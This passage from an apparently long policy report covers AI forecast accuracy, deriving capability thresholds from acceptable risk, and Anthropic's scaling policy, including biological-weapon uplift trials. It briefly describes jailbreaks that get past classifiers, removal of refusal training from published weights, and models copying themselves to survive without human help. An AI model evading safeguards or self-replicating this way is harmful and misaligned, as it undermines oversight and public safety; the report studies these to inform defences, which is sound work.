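| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Cotra, who came third in the survey, was too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath but underestimated revenue, predicting only $17 billion. Later revenue forecasts were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they had reached $100 billion by July. If AI did better on tests than in practical use, we would expect the opposite result, with benchmarks rising on schedule and sales disappointing. But customers can pay for agents that still fail at many tasks, so strong revenue doesn't rule out such a gap.

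Sceptics were right about the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none, so the progress in mathematics was a very poor guide to what would happen to jobs. Todd also wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. At the end of 2025, AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks, slightly more than the typical forecast of 4%.

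Company leaders' forecasts have mostly been too early. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would soon be writing 90% of code, a forecast one LEAP expert called "a fantastic dud". *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, marks both as missed, along with a claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September, the only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

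Todd judges the leaders much less harshly. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been roughly right. The two verdicts differ partly because the website counts a forecast as missed if the event happens even slightly after the deadline. That is a fair way to judge a promise, but someone estimating warning time needs to know how late the event was. If the answer is two years, a forecast of one year is more useful than a forecast of thirty. Some of the boldest claims are still open, including Amodei's that AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

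### Where the errors came from

Todd blames his early forecasts mainly on averaging two trends. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one. Cotra did something similar. Starting from 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, METR's doubling times for its original tasks give these horizons for the end of 2026:

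| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours |

Averaging is reasonable for someone who needs a single number and doesn't know which trend will hold, but it can hide the faster case, which matters most for preparation. Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours was well below the 62 hours the newest trend implied. A forecaster could instead report each trend's result with a probability, and a government could then judge whether it would be ready in the faster case.

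Todd also admits he misread percentages, not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, on which steady progress multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in each period. If the odds double each time, a score of 2% becomes 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and then 91%. A forecast that adds two points each period, based on the first step, will be too low from the second period onward.

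This mistake cannot explain all of the surprise on FrontierMath, because even a careful extrapolation made at the end of 2025 would have been much too low. Between April and December 2025, the score rose from 19% to 40.7%, which roughly tripled the odds. The same growth in the odds over the next nine months would have given about 67%. A straight line through the percentages gives a similar figure, because an S-curve is nearly straight in the middle. The actual score was 94%, a more than twentyfold rise in the odds. Odds are very sensitive near 100%, but even a score of 90% would have meant a thirteenfold rise.

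The third error was to assume that making discoveries is much harder for AI than solving hard exercises. Many LEAP panellists with low forecasts argued that Millennium problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs, and that success on olympiad problems, which gifted school students solve in an afternoon with known techniques, is weak evidence that AI can solve them. Todd made a milder version of the assumption. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had applied it to his own profession in 2025, arguing that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters and seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) revised that view, partly because models had begun to solve important open problems. Human forecasters may still have a slight lead. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professionals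 did better than the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin so small that chance could easily explain it.

Research is still harder for AI than exercises. In 2026, mathematicians assembled 49 open problems as a successor to FrontierMath's fourth tier. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn AI had solved five of them alone and people working with AI had solved another five. OpenAI's 372 papers came from about 4,000 problems it gave its model, a success rate of 9%. In a test by First Proof (2026), the best system solved nine out of ten shorter research problems, which had known solutions of at most 12 pages. The panellists were right that there was a gap between exercises and research, but wrong about how long AI would take to close it, because a model that solves one open problem in ten can solve hundreds by attempting thousands.

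### How much the record can prove

There are more forecasts here than separate events to score them against. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together, perhaps because the benchmarks measure the same underlying ability. If the models of 2026 were better than people expected, forecasts of mathematics, coding and time horizons would all be too low for the same reason. Someone who counts each low forecast as a separate failure will be too confident that the next forecast will also be too low.

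A single surprise is also weaker evidence against a probability than it feels, because events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. AI's solution of a Millennium problem favours a forecaster who said 50% over one who said 10% by a factor of five. That is a good reason to trust the 10% forecaster less, but a few later results could reverse that judgement. Some panellists had also given low probabilities because they doubted that a solution could count in time, since the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award.

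Some older evidence suggests that the tendency is real. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters and experts made predictions on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were evidently not cautious about every technology.

The choice of questions also affects the results. Survey writers pick benchmarks that they expect to move, and companies then work on the ones that attract attention, as mathematics did. In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners complained in September 2026 that AI companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark was harming their science. The surprise in mathematics may therefore be larger than in fields where companies try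 less hard or where nobody can check an answer quickly. AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias because it collects the loudest predictions, and the people who make them are more likely to promise too much.

Most of the scorers also have a stake in the result. Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so his conclusion that he was too cautious supports his wider case. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, though their assessment was unfavourable. They also published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction with its outcome, so readers who disagree with how they grouped the predictions can recalculate the pace.

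## Deriving a capability threshold from an acceptable level of risk

Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, so tying preparations to a capability threshold is safer than tying them to a date. Setting a threshold still requires deciding which capability matters and how much of it is too much. When Karnofsky (2024) wrote *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, three leading companies had published detailed thresholds but had explained little about how they chose them.

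Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a way to derive them. Their paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which has almost the same title as the OECD's summary of expert discussions, starts from a risk threshold, meaning a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm. The derivation has three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
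2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to the harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

That level of ability becomes the capability threshold. A developer whose model reaches it has to add safeguards that bring the risk back under the limit before going ahead.

The risk from an AI model is hard to estimate before each release. In aviation, American regulators require that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing has a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, and engineers can estimate this risk using long records of failures. AI has few past incidents to learn from. The risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how good society's defences are, and governments know more about both than AI companies do. Testers can measure a model's capabilities with much less uncertainty,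 so Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use the risk threshold to help set them. Training compute is an even less direct measure of harm, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

Setting the limit in advance also means that a company doesn't choose it when it has a finished model and a launch date, and therefore a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

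### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government will tolerate an added probability of 0.1% a year that somebody uses a particular AI model to cause a certain disaster. Suppose also that 2,000 people would try, once a year each. When the chances are this small, the total added probability is roughly the number of attackers multiplied by the added chance for each one, so:

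maximum added chance per attacker = 0.001 / 2,000 = 0.0000005

The AI model must therefore raise each attacker's chance of success by no more than 5 in 10 million. No experiment could measure such a small change directly, so the risk model has to break the attack into stages.

Say there are five stages, and an attacker without the model has a 3% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.03⁵, or about 0.24 in 10 million. Adding the permitted 5 gives 5.24 in 10 million, which an attacker reaches with a 5.5% chance at each stage. The capability threshold in this example is therefore the ability to raise a novice's chance of success at each stage from 3% to 5.5%. Researchers can test for this kind of change with an uplift study, which uses harmless tasks of similar difficulty to compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources.

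The number of attackers is the input most likely to be wrong. The table shows the effect of a tenfold error in either direction.

| Would-be attackers | Maximum added chance for each | Success per stage at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 in 10 million | 8.7% |
| 2,000 | 5 in 10 million | 5.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.5 in 10 million | 3.8% |

A tenfold error in the estimated number of attackers changes the limit on each attacker's chance of success tenfold, but it changes the capability threshold, the success rate per stage, by a factor of only about 1.5. For the same reason, a small error in measuring the success rate per stage produces a much larger error in the estimated risk. If a study finds 5.5% when the true rate is 8.7%, the added risk is ten times the limit. Reliably distinguishing 3% from 5.5% would take about 1,000 participants in each group.

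In practice, some stages are harder than others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which applies a six-step version of this approach to cyberattacks, points out that a risk model can reveal bottlenecks, where a single ability makes a whole path to harm possible. Testers can then concentrate on that ability.

The threshold also depends on the safeguards. If they stop nine in ten attackers from getting any help, 200 attackers remain and the first row of the table applies. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, cannot count on that protection. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

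### How much risk is acceptable

Nobody has recommended 0.1% a year, and regulators in other industries are usually far stricter. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the risk is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, and above 1 in a billion a year under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. These limits cover different activities, so they aren't directly comparable, but they differ by a factor of 100,000. The choice of an acceptable risk can therefore change the answer much more than a tenfold error about attackers.

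Some regulators also treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. Under the Dutch rule for nuclear plants, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less likely.

Koessler and her co-authors found three common ways to choose a limit on risk. Regulators look at risks people already accept (such as driving), copy limits from other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. The co-authors think AI may need a cost-benefit analysis because its possible benefits have no close parallel, but they admit that this is extremely difficult. Maritime regulators have used company revenue to measure benefits, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

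Whoever sets the limit also has to specify which risks it covers. American regulators once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. If a government applied the 0.1% in the example separately to ten kinds of AI disaster, it would be accepting a total risk of about 1% a year.

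AI companies have mostly avoided such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance, because the policy referred to "severe public safety risks" without saying what probability of them would be acceptable. Koessler and her co-authors complain that companies tend to ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and ignore how likely that is. This can make thresholds too strict or too loose.

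### When to act on uncertain evidence

Tests rarely show for certain whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer may miss a real crossing or delay a harmless model, and the two mistakes don't cost the same. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed, and count the cost of a needless delay as 1. If a missed crossing costs 20, waiting costs 20p on average and acting costs 1 − p. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

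20p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/21, or about 5%

The developer should therefore act long before a crossing becomes more likely than not. If a missed crossing and a delay were equally harmful, the developer should act when the probability of a crossing reaches 50%, but if a missed crossing were 100 times as harmful, that threshold would fall to about 1%.

This justifies a "cannot rule out" standard, under which a developer treats a threshold as crossed unless it has good evidence to the contrary. No test can rule out a crossing completely, so the standard needs a cutoff probability, and the cost ratio determines it. If the ratio is 20 to 1, a developer can rule out a crossing when its probability is below about 5%.

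Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, describe a statistical version in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. A developer can compare the threshold with either the average uplift in a study or the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose the threshold is an improvement of 8 percentage points, and a study finds an average of 4, with an interval from −2 to 10. The average is below the threshold but the upper end is above it, so the developer can't yet rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Raman and colleagues would respond with a larger study. Four times as many participants would halve the width of the interval, and if the average stayed at 4, the new interval of 1 to 7 would be entirely below the threshold. A developer judged by the average would have little reason to pay for the larger study,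 so using the upper end encourages more careful testing.

Most alarms under the 5% rule will be false. Of the models that just reach 5%, about 19 in 20 will not have crossed the threshold. Each false alarm may delay a useful product or block legitimate research, since drug discovery and weapons development use some of the same biology. When false alarms are frequent, people also learn to ignore the next one, and customers move to less careful competitors.

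The remedy is to match the response to the probability of a crossing. Suppose that needless safeguards do 1 unit of harm, a needless pause in development does 10, and a missed crossing does 20. Extra safeguards are then worthwhile at a probability of 5%, but pausing is worthwhile only above 33%.

Several small probabilities can also combine into a larger one. If a model has a 4% chance of having crossed each of six independent thresholds, none of the six triggers the 5% rule, but the chance that the model has crossed at least one is 22%. A developer considering a single response to all six, such as postponing release, should use the combined figure.

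### The safety margin

A test describes a model on the day of the test. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and tests six months apart, the measured quantity grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, before anyone looks again. A developer that raises the alarm only at the dangerous level could find that its models passed that level months ago. The safety margin, the distance between the alert and the dangerous level, has to cover this growth and any further growth while the developer prepares its response:

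margin = 2^((time between tests + time to respond) / doubling time)

| Tests | Time to respond | Margin at 3.6 months per doubling | Margin at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | none (safeguards ready) | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Every 6 months | none | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Every 6 months | 3 months | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Every 6 months | 12 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |

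Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 167 hours, the illustrative threshold from the warning-time example. A developer that tests every six months and has safeguards ready could set its alert at 53 hours. If the safeguards took a year to build, the alert would have to be at about five hours, which the best public models reached around the end of 2025. Preparing safeguards early therefore lets a developer set the alert much higher, with fewer false alarms. The alert should be lower if measurement error means the true horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one. With safeguards ready, the dangerous level would then need to be 7.3 times the alert, rather than 3.2 times.

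Raman and colleagues recommend a margin for similar reasons. For models whose weights the developer will publish, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. That margin may be too small on a scale where models' scores double every 3.6 months, because it gives 3.6 months' notice, which is less than the gap between tests. It could be plenty where progress is slower.

The formula works only for a quantity that grows steadily and tracks the danger. The ability to complete a task with many steps can appear suddenly, so testers should apply the formula to success at each step rather than to success on the whole task.

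### Starting from the ability instead of the limit

Karnofsky skips the numerical limit and looks directly for "tripwires", abilities serious enough to justify costly safeguards or a delay. A tripwire should meet five conditions:

- There is a plausible account of how the ability would lead to harm.
- Reducing the risk would be difficult, because a company can simply adopt an easy fix straight away.
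- The potential damage is very high.
- The description is clear enough for someone to design a test from it.
- Models might acquire the ability fairly soon.

Karnofsky's criterion for damage is a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. A risk threshold would make explicit the judgement behind these words. If nontrivial meant 1% and substantial meant 10%, the expected loss would be at least $1 billion in both cases, but another reader could choose figures ten times higher or lower.

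The conditions exclude some familiar worries. AI could make large-scale fraud easier, for example, but banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents, before the losses became enormous. Six candidate tripwires remain. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: guiding a non-expert through making one, and helping moderately resourced state programmes match the best experts. Two concern cyberattacks: helping a state of modest means match the top intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws. The other two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky considers the case for the two cyber tripwires weaker than the case for some others. The NotPetya attack of 2017, one of the most damaging on record, cost an estimated $10 billion, while a pandemic can cost trillions.

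Each tripwire has a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For the first weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Cheaper tests can cover abilities that the full task requires, and if a model fails them, that is good evidence that it is below the tripwire. But if a model passes the limit eval, no practical test remains that could show it is below the tripwire. Karnofsky would then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability and act on that assumption, which amounts to the "cannot rule out" standard.

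Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage. This is a reason to want outside checks on the list, though strict tripwires would also impose costs on those companies.

The Berkeley proposal covers more kinds of harm. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, Raman and colleagues include discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption, because harm can build up without any single catastrophe. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds now, without waiting for reliable estimates. But some of these thresholds are too vague to apply. One concerns systems that can displace "a substantial number of jobs" without adequate help for the people affected, which leaves open how many jobs and what help would be adequate. Their weapons threshold is easier to test. A model crosses it if it is substantially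 more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as the internet and technical manuals.

Raman and colleagues also disagree with Koessler and her co-authors about benefits, holding that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and her co-authors would consider benefits when setting the limit. A government could combine these views by weighing benefits when it chooses the limit and then refusing to reconsider it for each promising model.

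### Compared with what?

Uplift is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can loosen a threshold in a way that is easy to miss. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that members' policies generally use in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without more safeguards. Once a model crosses it, companies use an acceptable development or deployment threshold to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to proceed.

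For the second decision, a company can compare risk with what was available at a fixed date, such as 2023, or with what is available when it releases the model. A fixed baseline is consistent, but if competitors release similar models with weaker safeguards, a company that keeps to it may lose ground without improving safety much. A moving baseline permits what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose ten models in succession each add 0.05% a year to the probability of the disaster in the example. Each is within the 0.1% limit compared with its predecessor, but together they add 0.5% a year, five times the limit.

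Raman and colleagues reject assessing a model's risk only by comparison with other AI models, particularly when its weights are published, because nobody can withdraw them. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies also included the models they expected from competitors in the comparison, each could justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others would. These are strong arguments for keeping a fixed baseline for the total risk, even if a company also calculates how much risk its own model adds.

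### What experts think

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about many of these questions in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by Oxford's AI governance initiative. Schuett also co-wrote the proposal to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, so the survey partly tests its lead author's own idea.

In September and October 2024, the researchers invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants. The table gives average ratings for some statements.

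| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| A company should add safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 1.23 |
| Models of how harm could happen should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| A company without adequate safeguards should pause | 0.83 |
| Uplift studies should inform capability thresholds | 0.61 |
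| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Only governments should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Only AI companies should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Experts therefore supported the derivation only mildly. They supported working out how harm could happen much more strongly than setting an acceptable probability for it. They were evenly balanced, at 0.00, on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule such as a ban on release, mainly because they distrusted the risk estimates. Koessler and her co-authors likewise advise letting risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

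People in the private sector favored the derivation even less, rating it −0.08 on average, against 0.70 for everyone else. They also tended to oppose separate thresholds for models with published weights (−0.42 against 0.52). These gaps may be less reliable than they look, because the averages Schuett and colleagues report are consistent with groups of only 12 people in the private sector and 33 outside it.

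Another important limitation of the survey, which its researchers acknowledge, is that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea. Some participants volunteered doubts.

### Doubts about the method

Most of these doubts concern the estimates. If nobody knows whether there are 200 attackers or 20,000, a limit of 5 in 10 million looks like false precision. According to the OECD, experts at the AI Action Summit raised this problem because AI changes quickly and has so many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The reply is only partly convincing, since attackers, unlike reactor parts, might change their plans to get around a safety measure.

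Uncertainty about an input is still a poor reason to leave it out. Suppose 200, 2,000 and 20,000 attackers are equally likely. The average is 7,400, so the permitted added chance falls from 5 in 10 million to about 1.4 in 10 million. Accounting for the uncertainty makes the limit stricter because the high estimate raises the average more than the low estimate reduces it. A developer that sets a threshold without any calculation also assumes some number of attackers, but nobody can inspect that assumption.

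Newer work tries to improve the estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities so that new evidence about one updates the others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm AI adds, and uses benchmark scores to estimate quantities like the success rates in the example. A regulator could then recalculate the risk for each new model. But the risk estimate can be no more reliable than the benchmark is at predicting success on the real task, and agents have done much worse on real work than on benchmarks.

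A threshold can be useful even though abilities grow gradually and any exact line is arbitrary. Nothing special happens between 5.4% and 5.5% in the example. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but they are useful because drivers know them in advance and the police can check them. Gradual growth is a better argument for having several thresholds than for having none. The British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The surveyed experts rated this arrangement highly, at 0.90.

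Dangers that nobody has listed are harder to deal with, because the derivation can't produce a threshold for a path to harm that is missing from the risk model. Companies' lists are also similar, and participants at the summit warned of groupthink. Some developers watch how people use their models after release and consult experts in other fields, which may catch a new danger while it is still small. A government could also reserve part of the acceptable risk for unknown dangers. Reserving half of the 0.1% would lower the limit for each attacker to 2.5 in 10 million. This would provide some protection if the list were slightly incomplete, but very little if it were badly mistaken.

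Koessler et al. would ideally have regulators set the acceptable level of risk, because the public bears the harm. Companies would then derive capability thresholds from it, and regulators would check their work. Without that check, a company could loosen its limit tenfold by assuming 200 attackers instead of 2,000. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that the final decision about acceptable risk needs public debate, although its members have been setting their own thresholds in the meantime.

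The surveyed experts were neutral (−0.03) about governments setting the outer limits and companies filling in the details. They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Some worried that members of the public know too little about the technology to contribute. But the inputs to the worked example require different kinds of knowledge. Intelligence agencies are best placed to estimate the number of attackers, and testers can measure success at each stage. Choosing between 0.1% and 0.01% a year is a judgement about how much risk people are willing to accept, and technical experts have no special authority to make it.

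## Anthropic's thresholds and the risk of biological weapons

Anthropic published its first capability thresholds in September 2023, in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It has revised the policy eight times since, though not every revision changed a threshold. The threshold for biological weapons is a practical example of the method, because Anthropic's models have come close enough to it that the company has had to decide what to do.

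### Safety levels and the rule for re-testing

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels of American laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level describes what a model can do and what safeguards it needs. ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own models of the time in ASL-2. These models sometimes gave weapons-related information that a search engine wouldn't find, but too unreliably to be much use. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

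Anthropic would measure the added risk of misuse against search engines and textbooks, excluding other companies' AI models. This fixed baseline prevents "risk creep". The company also promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

Anthropic can keep such a promise only if it notices in time, so it committed to re-testing its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better methods. For example, a model trained with twice the computing power of the last one, using a method twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. The company would also test every three months to catch improvements in prompting and tools that need no new training run.

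The tests were meant to raise the alarm early, at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger begins at 600 units, for example, the alarm should be raised at 100. A model that narrowly avoids the alarm at 99 units is tested again at 396 at the latest, after a fourfold increase. The remaining factor of 1.5 between 396 and 600 lets training continue during the testing.

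This rule has an advantage over a calendar because faster scaling brings the next test forward. But it works only if someone knows how much effective compute separates a model that reaches the warning threshold from a dangerous one, and nobody did. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. Its latest round of tests had also been three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but dropped the fixed buffer and lengthened the calendar interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse.

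### The decision of May 2025

By May 2025, the weapons threshold for ASL-3 was called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set it at the ability to significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model that helped only experts would not cross this threshold, though it might cross a higher one, CBRN-4, for substantial help to state programmes that already have expert teams. Anthropic worried about novices because there are so many of them, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

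Anthropic applied the "cannot rule out" standard, so it had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or else treat the model as having crossed it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, stayed under ASL-2, but it had improved enough on some weapons-related tasks that Anthropic began preparing stronger safeguards for its successor. In May the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several weapons-related tasks and behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less and stayed under ASL-2.

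Anthropic had also run a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The company roughly estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable, and that one of five times or more added significant risk. The groups were small, and if each average were off by five points, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.4, so the trial could not establish whether the uplift was above or below 2.8.

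Anthropic never concluded that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It said it was still evaluating the model and might return to the weaker safeguards.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read a conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of harmful content. To train them, Anthropic listed forbidden, borderline and acceptable uses, and generated artificial examples of each. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's advisers expected most of the danger to come from help with long, failure-prone processes, so the classifiers were meant mainly to defeat "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its safeguards question after question, rather than to stop someone looking up an isolated fact. Anthropic also paid outsiders who reported such jailbreaks, monitored conversations afterwards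 with slower and more accurate methods, and exempted some vetted researchers. To protect the model's weights from theft, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and required a second person's approval for sensitive actions.

Some legitimate users had harmless requests blocked, and every conversation needed more computing power. Anthropic called the extra computation moderate and expected wrongful blocking to affect only a narrow range of requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the method, reports that an earlier version cut the success rate of artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. That version used 23.7% more computation and increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Security was probably a larger burden, since Anthropic expected the ASL-3 standard to occupy 5 to 10% of its employees. These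 burdens are still small compared with the harm from a successful attack, so the precaution was reasonable even if the model was fairly unlikely to have crossed the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" biological capability under its own safety framework, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Like Anthropic, OpenAI released its product but added safeguards because of this uncertainty.

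### High scores and small measured uplift

Evidence on biological uplift comes from three kinds of study, which give rather different impressions.

Results on question-and-answer tests look the most alarming. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, some of which require interpreting an image. Expert virologists with internet access got an average of 22.1% right on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right and outscored 94% of the experts.

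In trials where people write plans or answers, the measured effect of AI help has grown. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on written tasks, half with only the internet and half with GPT-4 as well. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 a year later, participants scored an average of 25% without the model and 63% with it, though the tasks and scoring differed from OpenAI's.

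Laboratory trials address the real question most directly. The largest so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with a largest gap of 69% to 55%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

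An AI model could beat nearly every virologist on a test in spring, yet in summer AI made no measurable difference to whether novices completed the work. Both results can be right. A test supplies a well-posed question, but a novice at a bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, recognise a bad answer and do the work by hand. The test also compares the model with experts, whereas uplift is the difference between novices with the model and novices with only the internet, where much of the same information is available. Finally, better advice at one stage of a process doesn't help people who fail at another.

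The trial was also too small to rule out an important effect. With four successes in one group and five in the other, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 points in favour of AI. A 6-point gain from AI would nearly double the success rate. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

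Small effects at each stage can also compound. If AI made each of five stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the stages were independent, the whole series would be 5.4 times as likely to succeed. Using the ends of the estimated range gives between a fifth of the original chance and more than 120 times that chance. The upper figure is not a serious forecast, but a range this wide shows that even a good trial provides little evidence about a threshold that concerns the whole path to a weapon.

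Such a trial also describes old models by the time it is finished. Anthropic (2026) reported that the results of an extensive laboratory trial it had supported remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available before the study ended. Anthropic's models also passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. It called this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

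The trial result is reassuring about mid-2025 models used by novices who had a few weeks to learn. But it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026, which may be better at the things that held those novices back, such as spotting a mistake from a vague description.

### The policy of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, and it has revised it four times since. Version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. The table compares three versions.

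| | September 2023 (1.0) | May 2025 (2.2) | July 2026 (3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
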